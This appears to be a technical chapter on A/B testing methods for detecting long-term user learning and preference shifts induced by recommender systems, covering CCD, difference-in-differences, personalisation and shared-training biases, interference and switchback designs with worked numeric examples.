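CCD requires engineers to reassign users every day, which many experiment systems don't support. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose a method that works with an ordinary A/B test. It uses difference-in-differences, a technique that compares how much two groups have changed:

user learning = (treated at the end − treated at the start) − (control at the end − control at the start)

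In the banner example on an ordinary day, this gives (12 − 13) − (10 − 10) = −1, the same as CCD. A holiday that adds two points for everyone also cancels out here. But if the holiday adds two points to the small banner and four to the large one, the estimate becomes (16 − 13) − (12 − 10) = +1. This has the wrong sign because the method assumes a constant direct effect and so counts any change in that effect as a change in users.

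Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but say that seasonal interactions large enough to matter are rare in practice. Hohnhold and colleagues found the opposite. They probably disagree because they were mostly looking for different effects. Sadeghi's team at Microsoft often wanted to detect large reactions that faded within days, while Hohnhold's team at Google wanted to detect small changes that built up over months. A change in preferences is more likely to resemble the changes Google looked for, which favours CCD.

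An effect can also fade because the treatment changed, so investigators should check that it stayed the same before interpreting the fading as a change in users. In one of Microsoft's examples, one group of users saw a special page about new features the first time they opened an updated Microsoft application, while the other saw the regular page with a small notice. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the group shown the special page over the first three days, but by the third week the difference was no longer statistically significant. The method detected user learning in the first week. But both groups saw the regular page from the second launch on, so the gap would have shrunk even if nobody had learned anything.

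The main attraction of difference-in-differences is precision. Sadeghi and colleagues compare it with a version of CCD that divides users into k equal groups and moves them to the new system one after another. With n users in total, variance σ² for a single user and correlation ρ between the same user's results at two times, the variances of the two estimates are:

- CCD: 2kσ²/n
- difference-in-differences: 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n

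For a two-week test with daily comparisons, k is 15. If ρ is 0.5, CCD needs 7.5 times as many users for the same precision. Google's version reduces this requirement by taking its one-day users from the control pool and returning them the next day.

The advantage also depends on how users join. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, ran simulations at Huawei in which users entered the experiment on different days, and the confidence intervals for difference-in-differences were about 40% wider than those for CCD. We would expect this if all the groups are the same size and a user's clicks on different days are almost uncorrelated, because difference-in-differences then adds up the noise from four averages instead of two.

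Simionato and colleagues halved the width of the CCD intervals by using more of the data. Investigators can estimate the learning effect after five days by comparing Monday's and Saturday's newcomers on Saturday, or Tuesday's and Sunday's newcomers on Sunday. Simionato and colleagues' method averages all such comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In their simulation, users' entry days were random. In a real product, frequent users tend to appear first, so Monday's newcomers may differ from Saturday's in more than their exposure. Investigators need to randomise the starting dates to avoid this.

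### Predicting where the change will stop

If learning follows an exponential curve, investigators can estimate its final size before it gets there:

learning after time t = L × (1 − e^(−βt))

L is the final learning effect and β is the learning rate. The half-life, the time it takes to get halfway to L, is easier to picture than β. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect of social media feed changes on the number of daily users has a half-life of around a month. If the banner's final effect is −1 point and its half-life is four weeks, the effect will be −0.29 points after two weeks, −0.5 after four and −0.88 after twelve.

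Early data often can't determine the curve. A final effect of −1 with a half-life of four weeks implies −0.16 points after one week and −0.29 after two. A final effect of −0.5 with a half-life of 11 days implies −0.18 and −0.29. No realistic two-week experiment could tell these curves apart, although the final effect is twice as large in one as in the other. In a 14-day simulation by Sadeghi and colleagues, where the true learning rate was 0.33 per day, CCD gave an average estimate of 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1. Difference-in-differences did far better, at 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05, but the simulation contained no seasonal interaction that could bias it.

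With Google's common learning rate, a single good measurement determines the final effect if earlier studies have established the half-life. But the rate has to carry over to the new case, and LinkedIn's results show that it can differ even between groups of users on one platform. It can also differ between products. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study by the music service Pandora in which changing the number of ads could have more than twice the effect after a year that it had after two months. An effect that builds from zero with a half-life of one month would be three-quarters complete after two months, so it could not double after that.

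*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes predicting a new experiment's long-term effect from its early data and a large collection of completed experiments, rather than from one curve. The prediction is less reliable the less the new experiment resembles the old ones. Sigerson and colleagues say that few companies have enough long experiments to learn from. A first attempt at detecting preference shifts will have no such experiments to draw on.

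### How many users, and for how long

A common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group:

users per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ effect²

The 16 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. For a click-or-no-click outcome, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. At a click rate of 10%, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

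Detecting the direct effect of three points then takes 1,600 users per group. Detecting the learning effect of one point takes 14,400, and an effect of 0.1 points takes 1.44 million, because an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many users. A company that plans its test around the direct effect will usually have too few users to detect learning, and a result of "no significant learning" means little without a confidence interval.

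Short experiments also make changes in users harder to detect. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. With a half-life of four weeks, viewers would have completed only 29% of their change by then, and detecting it would take about 170,000 users per group, instead of the 14,400 needed to detect the full change. The same report describes an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This suggests that short tests are often good enough for launch decisions, but users may still have changed. In the banner example, viewers change while the total effect is positive at both the start and the end.

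Running the test for longer gives users time to change but does little to reduce noise. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, examined 500 experiments at YouTube. After 14 days, the confidence interval for the number of daily users was on average only 24% narrower than after one day. With new people every day, it would have been 73% narrower. The relationship is roughly:

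width after T days ÷ width after one day ≈ √(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

Here ρ is the correlation between the same user's results on different days. The 24% figure implies that ρ is about 0.55, in which case even running the experiment indefinitely would narrow the interval by only about 26%.

The one-day group in Google's version of CCD doesn't have this problem, because it consists of new people each day. The video service needs about 51,000 a day to collect 1.44 million over four weeks. The group treated throughout has to be large from the start. Data from before the experiment can help by removing stable differences between users. By Li and Yu's formula, two weeks of earlier data would cut the width of a two-week test's interval to about a third when ρ is 0.55. The gain is likely to be smaller in a three-month study, because people's habits drift.

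Li and Yu's calculations assume that the effect is the same every day, but a study of user learning can't assume that. Averaging over the whole three months would mix new viewers with experienced ones. It is better to average over a few weeks near the end, using whole weeks so that weekends don't distort the result.

### Lost identifiers and people who leave

Group assignments become less reliable the longer an experiment runs. Microsoft warns that users who clear their cookies can be assigned to the other group on their next visit, and recommends using cookies only for short experiments. If, by day 90, 40% of the "treated throughout" group had recently arrived this way from the small-banner group, the measured learning effect would be about −0.6 points instead of −1.

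Sadeghi and colleagues suggest restricting the analysis to cookies that were in the experiment from the start. This removes the newcomers, but the result applies only to people who rarely clear their cookies. LinkedIn avoided most of the problem by using member accounts instead of cookies. Accounts don't help when several people share one, as families often do with a video service.

People who leave cause a more serious error. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists this survivorship bias among several problems that can affect the results of a long experiment more than the treatment does. Suppose half of the viewers with the large banner click on it 20% of the time and half click 6% of the time, for an average of 13%. Over three months, a quarter of the frequent clickers quit the service. The average among the remaining viewers is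 then 12%. CCD would show a learning effect of −1 percentage point even though no remaining viewer had changed.

Dropout can also hide harm. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that inserts ads between programmes. Average ad clicks among active users rose at first and then returned almost to normal, so the long-term effect looked like zero. But this average left out the users the ads had driven away, and total clicks over users' remaining time with the service fell.

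Counting everyone who was in the experiment at the start, with zero clicks for those who have left, gives an accurate total. That total combines departures with changes in the people who stay, so investigators should also report the share of users who left each group. They can also compare how the remaining members of each group behaved in the pre-period. If those who stayed with the large banner already clicked less then, dropout probably explains at least part of the apparent learning. Ratings and test menus have no natural zero for people who have left, so they still require the follow-up described earlier.

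### Novelty and false alarms

People often react to a change simply because it is new. In an experiment that Sadeghi and colleagues describe, Microsoft's news site replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the gain on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. People probably kept clicking in the hope of reaching their usual inbox, until they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying them.

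This is user learning in the technical sense, but nobody's preferences changed. CCD always has this problem because its one-day group is seeing the new system for the first time. Surprise may raise that group's click rate, and the apparent decline among long-term users may only be the surprise wearing off. Adding a group that has had the large banner for two weeks helps show when the decline happened. Suppose that on day 90, viewers click 13% of the time on their first day with the banner, 12.1% after two weeks and 12% after three months. Most of the decline then happened early, as one would expect from novelty. If the two-week group clicked 12.7% of the time instead, most of the decline would have come after the first two weeks, and a shift in taste would be one possible explanation.

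Investigators also need to check that the design doesn't show a learning effect where there is none. Hohnhold and colleagues used negative controls, which are comparisons that should show no effect. The video service could give two groups the small banner for three months, label one "treated" and run the whole analysis. If the analysis shows a learning effect, the cause lies in the cookies, the logging or the calculations. The service could also look at an outcome that a banner couldn't plausibly affect, such as how often people update their payment details.

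Another check is whether more exposure produces more change. Viewers who see the large banner every day should change more than those who see it every other day. The service has to assign exposure at random, because otherwise the most exposed viewers will be those who watch the most. LinkedIn's results passed a version of this test, since dense and sparse ads moved click rates in opposite directions. At Google, ad quality predicted how users would change, and Hohnhold and colleagues point out that there is no reason a hidden fault in the cookies would vary with ad quality.

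## Separating changed users from changed recommendations

In the banner experiment, everyone with the large banner saw the same film in it. Suppose the video service instead lets its recommender choose a film for each viewer based on her past viewing and clicks. After three months with the large banner, a viewer has a different history than she would have had with the small one, so the recommender chooses different films for her. If she clicks more often than someone who has the large banner for only one day, her tastes may have changed, or the films may suit her better.

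CCD can't distinguish these explanations, because the two groups now share only a banner size on the day of the comparison. A post-period has the same problem. Everyone gets the small banner again, but the recommender keeps using data on what viewers did during the treatment. Luo and colleagues describe how this can prolong the effect of even a short campaign. If a recommender rarely shows a viewer some category, it collects little evidence about whether she likes it, so it can go on underestimating her interest in it. A temporary boost to that category supplies the missing evidence, and her feed stays different after the boost ends.

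### Three parts of the total effect

Let Y(w, r, u) be the average click rate on a given day, where each letter is 1 or 0:

- w is 1 if viewers see the large banner that day.
- r is 1 if the recommender uses histories that viewers built up with the large banner.
- u is 1 if the viewers themselves have lived with the large banner.

The total effect, Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0), then splits into three parts:

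direct effect = Y(1,0,0) − Y(0,0,0)

user learning effect = Y(1,0,1) − Y(1,0,0)

personalisation effect = Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,0,1)

The direct effect is the same as before. The user learning effect now counts only changes in the viewers themselves, because the recommender still chooses films as if those viewers had never had the large banner. The personalisation effect comes from letting the recommender use what viewers actually did while they had the banner. When we add the three lines, the middle terms cancel and leave the total.

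CCD compares viewers treated throughout, Y(1,1,1), with viewers treated for one day, Y(1,0,0). The difference is the user learning effect plus the personalisation effect. To separate the two effects, investigators need Y(1,0,1), which never occurs in normal use, so they have to interfere with the recommender to produce it.

The split also depends on which change is counted first. Investigators could instead measure user learning with the new recommendations in place, as Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,1,0). This gives the same result as the definition above if past exposure changes people's clicks by the same amount whatever the recommender shows them. It gives a larger loss if viewers have grown tired of crime dramas in particular and the recommender now shows more of them. The definition above suits the designs below because they all try to hold recommendations at what they would have been without the treatment.

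### A gain without any change in viewers

Suppose a streaming service puts a badge on award-winning films and expects viewers to learn over time that its recommendations are good. Film A has won an award. When the service recommends it, viewers watch it 5% of the time without the badge and 20% of the time with it. Film B has not won an award, so it never gets a badge, and viewers watch it 10% of the time when it is recommended. Nobody's preferences change during the experiment.

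In the control group, film B does better than film A (10% against 5%), so the recommender offers film B. Viewers who get badges for one day have the same kind of history as the control group, so they are offered film B too, and they watch it 10% of the time. Among viewers who have had badges throughout, film A has done better, so the recommender offers them film A, and they watch it 20% of the time. CCD therefore shows a "learning effect" of +10 points.

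All ten points are a personalisation effect. If the service had offered film A to both groups that day, both would have watched it 20% of the time. The direct effect is also zero, because the one-day viewers never see a badge.

Personalisation can also produce a false loss. Suppose the recommender learns from clicks, but the company measures how many films people finish. If badges attract clicks to long, slow films that most people abandon, the recommender will offer more of these films to viewers who have had badges for months. Those viewers will finish fewer films than the one-day group, even though their tastes haven't changed.

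### Freezing the history

The most direct remedy, CCD-Freeze, adds a group of viewers who have the large banner throughout but whose recommendations are based only on what they did before the experiment. The table gives invented results for day 90.

| Group | Banner that day | History the recommender uses | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Small | Current, from the small banner | 10% |
| Treated for one day | Large | Current, from the small banner | 13% |
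| Treated throughout, frozen | Large | From before the experiment | 12% |
| Treated throughout | Large | Current, from the large banner | 14% |

The user learning effect is 12 − 13 = −1 point, which means viewers have become less willing to click. The personalisation effect is 14 − 12 = +2 points, so better-chosen films have more than made up for the loss. CCD gives only the sum of these two effects, 14 − 13 = +1 point, which could be misread as a sign that viewers have come to like the large banner. Adding the direct effect of +3 points brings the total to +4 points.

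The weakness of this design is that a three-month-old history only approximates the history these viewers would have now without the large banner. If tastes and the catalogue have changed since then, outdated suggestions make the frozen group click less. Investigators can check for this by freezing the histories of some control viewers too. If those viewers click 9.5% of the time instead of 10%, outdated suggestions lower the click rate by about half a point, and the user learning effect is probably nearer −0.5 than −1.

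Freezing also makes the service worse for the people in the group. In the example, their click rate is two percentage points lower than it would be with normal recommendations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting a one-point difference at these click rates takes about 17,500 viewers per group, so the company has to give that many people worse recommendations for three months.

### Borrowing a history

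CCD-Switch keeps the recommendations current by basing them on another viewer's history. Engineers match each viewer in an extra group to a viewer in that day's one-day group who had a very similar history before the experiment. The extra group has the large banner throughout, but the recommender uses the matched viewer's history to choose films for each member. The difference between the extra group and the one-day group estimates user learning, and the difference between the group treated throughout and the extra group estimates personalisation.

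This accounts for a hit series or a new season, which also affects the matched viewer's history. But the match is never exact, because two people who watched the same films in spring may watch different ones in summer. It should improve as the pool of possible matches grows, and engineers can average over several matched viewers. Any error that a poor match adds to the user learning effect is subtracted from the personalisation effect, so their sum stays correct even when the split is wrong.

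Switch suits large services where people's behaviour drifts a lot, while freeze suits services where behaviour is stable or where engineers can't easily deliver one person's recommendations to another. Viewers in both the switch and freeze groups get suggestions that don't reflect how they respond to the new system. In the switch group, borrowed recommendations could also reveal something about the other person's viewing, though averaging reduces this risk.

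### Sharing a history

Clustered-CCD needs no extra group. Before the experiment, engineers group viewers with similar tastes into clusters, and the recommender uses each cluster's combined history instead of each viewer's own. Each cluster contains viewers treated throughout, viewers treated for one day and control viewers, and all of them get nearly the same recommendations. The ordinary CCD comparison then estimates user learning.

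The clusters have to stay fixed during the experiment. If engineers updated them, viewers who had started clicking on badges would be grouped together, and their recommendations would again depend on their treatment. Some of this dependence remains even in fixed clusters, though less in large ones, because each viewer's own clicks are part of the shared history. Engineers can also leave out a viewer's own clicks when choosing films for her, but her clicks still affect her neighbours' recommendations, and her neighbours' clicks then affect hers.

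A more serious limitation is that the shared history includes treated viewers, so nobody gets the recommendations they would have had without the treatment. The design estimates the user learning effect correctly only if that effect is the same under different recommendations. It can't measure the personalisation effect or the total effect, which require a separate A/B test with normal personalisation. Everyone in the experiment gets less personalised recommendations, and people with unusual tastes probably lose the most.

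The simplest option is to turn personalisation off for everyone. CCD then works as before, but all participants get a worse service. A company can reduce this harm by turning personalisation off only for a short measurement at the end.

### Evidence from ads and simulations

Researchers found this problem in one of Google's ad recommendation systems. In each of several CCD studies, they measured user learning with personalisation on, then again immediately after turning it off, so that people's past actions no longer affected which ads they saw. They adjusted the first measurement because users had had slightly less time to learn by then. The difference between the two measurements estimates the bias from personalisation.

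The gap was larger in studies where the two groups' personalisation differed more, and it had the same sign as that difference. This pattern is hard to explain by random measurement errors. However, Google used its own measure of the difference, so outsiders can't use the results to predict the size of the bias elsewhere. The comparison also assumes that switching personalisation off doesn't alter the learning effect. The readings with personalisation off support this assumption, because they were similar whatever kind of personalisation people had experienced before.

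A simulation based on the award-badge example tested the designs in a setting where the right answer was known. Each of the 4,000 viewers received one recommendation per period for 50 periods. A badge raised the chance of watching an award-winning film by 50 percentage points, and viewers' preferences never changed. The recommender used Thompson sampling, which recommends each type of film with a probability equal to the chance, given the data so far, that it is the better type.

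Ordinary CCD wrongly found positive user learning, while Freeze, Switch, Clustered-CCD and the version without personalisation all gave estimates close to zero. But Clustered-CCD overstated the direct effect because treated viewers shifted their whole cluster's recommendations toward award-winning films, so the one-day viewers saw more badges than they otherwise would have. Watch rates rose more slowly in Freeze and Switch than in ordinary CCD, and didn't rise at all without personalisation.

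The simulation's conditions favoured the designs. Viewers fell into four clusters, which made shared histories informative, and their tastes were stable, so frozen histories did not go out of date. Because no simulated viewer changed, the test shows that the designs avoid a false alarm, but not that they would detect a real change.

A second simulation shows why early CCD results can mislead when both effects are present. The final user learning effect was set at −3 and the final personalisation effect at +1, with half-lives of about 28 and 9 days. After two weeks, user learning has reached −0.89 and personalisation +0.65, so CCD would show only −0.24, while the final sum is −2. Fitting one exponential curve to the combined data would estimate that sum poorly, because two exponential curves with different rates don't add up to another exponential curve. With separate measurements of each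 effect, 40 days of data were enough to estimate the final values with little error, although the simulation assumed that each effect's curve was exactly exponential.

### When every group trains the same model

In these designs, each viewer's history changes, but the model that turns histories into recommendations stays the same. In practice, companies retrain their models, usually on data from all groups, so what treated viewers do can change what control viewers see. The comparison between frozen and one-day viewers is still partly valid because the same retrained model serves both. But the one-day viewers have spent the previous months with recommendations that the treatment influenced.

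*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and looks for it in a test on a large recommender. The new algorithm promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. People in the control countries also watched more new content, particularly where past viewing had overlapped most with viewing in treated countries. In the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. The likely explanation is that clicks in treated countries taught the shared model which new content people liked. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

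Shared training can hide a preference shift. In the earlier crime-drama example, viewers would pick a crime drama from the test menu 45% of the time after six months with the new recommender and 42% with the previous one. If the shared model learns which crime dramas are popular from the new recommender's users, it will also recommend those dramas to the control group. If that raises the control group's rate to 44%, the experiment will show an induced shift of one point instead of three, because the control group no longer represents viewers who used the previous recommender on its own.

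Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the error more generally as the effect measured in a test minus the effect of launching the system for everyone:

bias = (new system in the test − new system at full launch) − (old system in the test − old system on its own)

Suppose a new recommender would reach a click rate of 14% at full launch but reaches only 12% when 5% of viewers have it, because it gets little data on the films it tends to recommend. The old recommender gets 10% on its own and 10.5% when it can also learn from the new recommender's data. The test shows a gain of 1.5 points, although a full launch would bring a gain of 4. The bias is (12 − 14) − (10.5 − 10) = −2.5 points.

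Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, expect tests to favour the old system in this way because its users supply most of the data. They report that a new thumbnail format had no clear effect in tests before two separate launches but a positive effect after each. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than before. They give no effect sizes. Shared training data is also only one possible cause, because creators redesigned their thumbnails to fit the new format, which would have raised clicks even without retraining.

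Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for a simplified recommender that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options. An algorithm that always shows whatever has done best so far may never discover a better option. If it shares data with an algorithm that experiments more, it benefits from the other's discoveries without making the failed attempts itself, and it can score higher in the test. When the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, sharing data doesn't change which one scores higher.

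Zheng and Zhao suggest gradually moving users to the algorithm that appears to have won the test, while checking for a reversal. If average results across all users get worse as that algorithm's share of users grows, the test has probably picked the wrong one. They also recommend a stage in which users are split equally between the old and new algorithms, which gives the new one more data and lets investigators see whether its measured effect grows.

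### Giving each group its own training data

The obvious remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's data. The control group's recommendations then no longer depend on what treated viewers do, and the new recommender learns only from treated viewers' data.

The new system also has less data to learn from. If it has 5% of viewers, its model gets about 5% of the data while the old one gets 95%, so it may perform worse for that reason alone. Making the two groups equal in size removes this imbalance, with everyone else left on the old system and out of the analysis. But both models still have less data than they would at full launch. Brennan and colleagues show that the comparison therefore understates the new system's advantage if the new system benefits more than the old one from additional data. In their simulations, shared training exaggerated how often users took up one algorithm's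 suggestions by almost a factor of ten in the worst cases. Separate training reduced the overall bias but sometimes introduced an error in the opposite direction.

In a preference study, viewers therefore see a weaker version of the recommender than the one the company would launch. A weaker recommender might promote crime dramas less effectively and so shift tastes less. In practice, Li and colleagues point out, a company would also have to count likes separately for each group and train and store separate neural networks, which becomes unmanageable when many tests run at once.

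Some methods keep part of the other group's data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) trains a model to predict which group each record probably came from, then gives records different weights when training the recommenders. In simulations, this had lower bias and variance than the alternatives. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) instead discards records on which two advertising models would have acted too differently. The paper evaluates each method by how closely the resulting model matched a reference model trained without the other model's data.

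In their simulation, separate training reduced the mismatch to about an eighth of its level under shared training. Also training each model on the roughly one-fifth of the other's records where both would have chosen the same ad reduced it further. Separate training worked much less well in a live test. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for the model with shared data and 10.74 for the one with separate data. One of the filters came close to the reference, at 20.02. The test covered one advertiser for three days, and the confidence intervals were too wide to rank the methods reliably.

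Separate training doesn't solve the problem this section began with. Viewers treated throughout still have different histories from viewers treated for one day, and now their recommendations also come from different models. Investigators can train the models separately during the three months, then pause retraining for a week of measurement in which a single model serves every group and ignores individual histories. That model should date from before the experiment, because one trained on treated viewers might suit them better than the others. Investigators should treat results from the first days of that week with caution, since viewers used to well-chosen films may click less simply because their recommendations have suddenly got worse.

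## Ruling out market-wide changes and spillovers

Once a company has launched a system for everyone, the easiest evidence to get is a comparison of before and after. Suppose the video service launches its new recommender, and average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 60 to 66 over the next six months. The company also kept a holdout, a randomly chosen group of viewers who stayed on the old recommender after the launch. Their satisfaction rose from 60 to 64. Four of the six points would probably have come anyway, perhaps because of a strong winter schedule, and two remain:

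(66 − 60) − (64 − 60) = 2 points

This is a total effect, like the result of an ordinary A/B test. To find out whether viewers' tastes changed, the company still has to show both groups the same test menu.

A holdout can be fairly small because all other viewers form the second group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 2 points requires about 8 × 25² ÷ 2² = 1,250 viewers in the holdout, half as many as each group would need in an evenly split test. But detecting a difference of 0.2 points requires 125,000 viewers, and engineers have to keep the old recommender running for all of them.

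### How a launch affects the holdout

The subtraction gives the right answer only if the launch doesn't affect the holdout. If the launch raised the holdout's satisfaction by a point, viewers would have reached only 63 without the launch, and the true effect is three points. If it lowered the holdout's satisfaction by a point, the true effect is one point. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

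Groups often interfere with each other because they buy from the same stock. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2022) gives an example with two users and three hotels with one room each. Algorithm 1 lists the hotels as A, B, C, and algorithm 2 lists them as C, B, A. A user wants the first hotel listed with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/8. If both users have algorithm 1, they often compete for hotel A, and each books it 0.375 times on average. In a test where one user has each algorithm, the user with algorithm 2 rarely wants hotel A, so the user with algorithm 1 books it 0.469 times on average. Across all three hotels, algorithm 1 brings 0.781 bookings per user in the test but only 0.711 when both users have it.

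The same problem can distort a study of preferences. If shoppers using a grocery app's new recommender buy all the dark roast, shoppers in the holdout group buy light roast instead. The difference between the groups' logged purchases then overstates how far the recommender has shifted tastes toward dark roast. If the app instead raises the price of dark roast, both groups pay more, and both may come to see the higher price as normal.

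Goli and colleagues also analysed a travel website that had tested one ranking algorithm against various others but never given it to all users. The algorithm's measured performance dropped abruptly when the site gave it to many more people. To predict the results of a full launch, they relied mostly on hotels whose position under the algorithm was close to their average position across all users. In the example above, hotel B is second on both lists, and its bookings are the same in the test as at full launch. They estimate that ordinary tests misjudged the algorithm's click rate by as much as 15% and its booking rate by as much as 29%. However, these figures come from a neural network's predictions, which nobody could check against a real launch.

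A small pilot before the launch and a small holdout after it have opposite weaknesses. Control users in the pilot are in a market that the new system has barely affected, but treated users don't yet experience the market that a full launch would create. After the launch, treated users experience that market, but the holdout no longer shows what would have happened without the system. Comparing treated users after the launch with control users from the pilot would avoid both problems, but the two measurements are months apart, so outside trends would distort the result again.

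Interference can also occur through popularity lists, shared training data and conversation. Someone in the holdout may start a crime series because colleagues outside the holdout keep discussing it. Like shared training data, such conversations make the experiment understate the shift the algorithm induces.

Competitors may also respond to the launch. If a rival service sees crime dramas doing well and buys more of them, viewers in both groups come across more crime dramas elsewhere, and comparing the groups won't reveal the change. The rival's purchases contribute to the induced shift if the comparison is with a world without the launch, where the rival wouldn't have bought those dramas. They don't if the comparison is with one viewer who stays on the old recommender while everyone else moves to the new one, because the rival would still have bought them.

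### Users, groups, markets or time slots

Companies can reduce interference by randomising larger units than single users, but this leaves them with fewer independent comparisons.

| Unit | Additional protection | What can still interfere | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | None beyond removing outside trends | Stock, prices, friends, rivals | Highest |
| Household or group of friends | Contact within the group | Stock, prices, rivals | Somewhat lower |
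| City or country | Local stock, local prices and most personal contact | National or global rivals, travel between markets | Low |
| Time slot in one market | Competition between users on different systems | Effects of earlier slots | Depends on the number of slots |

The loss of precision can be large because people in the same city have things in common, such as weather, local news and internet speed. If each city has n viewers and r is the correlation between two viewers in the same city, then:

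equivalent number of independent viewers = total viewers ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose the video service randomises 40 cities with 10,000 viewers each, and r is only 0.01. The 400,000 viewers then provide about as much information as 4,000 independent viewers. Detecting a rise in the crime share from 42% to 45% takes about 8,800 independent viewers in total, so the company has less than half of what it needs. If it randomised individual viewers instead, it would have 45 times as many as it needs. Adding viewers in the same cities hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 4,000 independent ones. The company needs about 90 cities, or fewer if it measures each city before the experiment and compares similar cities in pairs.

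Some markets can't be divided into separate groups for randomisation. Travellers from Lyon and Oslo compete for the same hotel rooms in Rome, so randomising by home city wouldn't prevent spillovers between them. Goli and colleagues considered randomising groups impractical for their travel site because it requires enough groups that don't affect each other and enough data from each.

A company can also measure the interference by randomising twice. It first randomly assigns each city either to keep the old recommender for everyone or to give the new one to half of its viewers, and then chooses those viewers at random. Suppose viewers on the old recommender pick crime dramas 42% of the time in cities where everyone has it and 43% of the time in cities where half have the new one. Any part of that one-point difference that isn't due to chance comes from living among people who have the new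 recommender.

### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment switches the whole market back and forth between two systems at random times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes a ride-hailing company that wants to test a new fare algorithm. If only some of a city's drivers had the algorithm, the others would change their behaviour too, so a switchback experiment gives all of them the same algorithm at any given time.

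The main difficulty is carry-over, an effect of an earlier treatment on outcomes in a later period. High fares at five o'clock may still affect how many drivers are on the road at six. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carry-over lasts at most m periods. They want to know what would happen if the company used the new system permanently, so they estimate:

average of Y_t(new in period t and the m periods before) − Y_t(old in period t and the m periods before)

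Their method uses only periods with an unbroken run of one system. It weights each by the inverse of the probability of such a run, which makes up for the discarded periods.

Flipping the coin too often leaves the company with few runs long enough to use, while flipping it too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Under the paper's assumptions, the best schedule is to flip a fair coin once every m periods, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. With 12 periods and m = 2, the company flips at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. In a simulation with 120 periods and m = 2, this schedule's worst-case variance was 26.8, compared with 33.7 for flipping every period.

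If the company assumes too short a carry-over, it will misjudge the permanent effect. In another simulation, the new system had a permanent effect of 9, with 3 from the current period and 3 from each of the previous two. An analysis that assumed a carry-over of one period gave an average estimate of about 6.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) instead throws out the data from a fixed "burn-in" period after each switch. In its model, carry-over fades with time. Halving the error of a standard switchback then takes at least eight times as much data without burn-in, but a little over four times as much with it.

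A lasting change in users is a form of carry-over, so a study of preferences needs the data that these methods remove or average away. Bojinov and colleagues point out that their estimate gives only the total effect and can't separate the current period's contribution from those of earlier ones. To find the carry-over, investigators can compare periods with the same current system but different histories.

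Suppose the video service flips a coin each month to choose one recommender for a whole country. At the end of each month, it shows the test menu to a new random sample of viewers. The table gives invented results for a case where carry-over lasts one month.

| Last month | This month | Crime share on the test menu |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40% |
| New | Old | 42% |
| Old | New | 45% |
| New | New | 48% |

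Under the old recommender, the carry-over is 42 − 40 = 2 points, and under the new one it is 48 − 45 = 3 points. If we ignored history and compared the average month under each recommender, we would estimate an effect of 46.5 − 41 = 5.5 points. The permanent effect is 48 − 40 = 8 points.

The carry-over may come from the market rather than the viewers. Last month's recommender may have changed the popularity list or led the service to license more crime dramas, and it left viewers with different histories. People who joined the service this month can help check this. If newcomers also pick more crime dramas when the service ran the new recommender the month before than when it ran the old one, at least part of the carry-over comes from the market. The check is only partial because newcomers may have friends on the service, and a reputation for crime dramas may attract people who already like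 them.

The bigger problem is that each of the four combinations occurs only about six times in 24 months. If the country's monthly figure fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate of the three-point carry-over has a standard error of about 1.2 points, even if thousands of viewers answer the menu each month. Running the experiment in 20 countries, each with its own coin flips, would reduce the standard error to about 0.26 points if the fluctuations are unrelated across countries.

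Measuring how long the carry-over lasts takes longer still. Bojinov and colleagues propose running two experiments designed for different lengths of carry-over. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the shorter length is probably wrong. In simulations with a true carry-over of two periods, this test rejected a length of one period at the 5% level only in the longest experiment, which had 2,010 periods (p = 0.037, compared with 0.163 for 1,020 periods). Bojinov and colleagues recommend an experiment more than 100 times as long as the carry-over, which means just over a week for surge pricing, whose effects fade within an hour or two, and 25 years for a change in taste that lasts three months.

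If the change in tastes is permanent, the assumption of limited carry-over fails, because the country's viewers never return to their original tastes after the first month with the new recommender. For slow changes, it is therefore better to use many markets, putting some through a single sequence, such as six months of the new recommender followed by two of the old one, and keeping the others on the old one throughout. This is the earlier post-period design, with markets in place of users.

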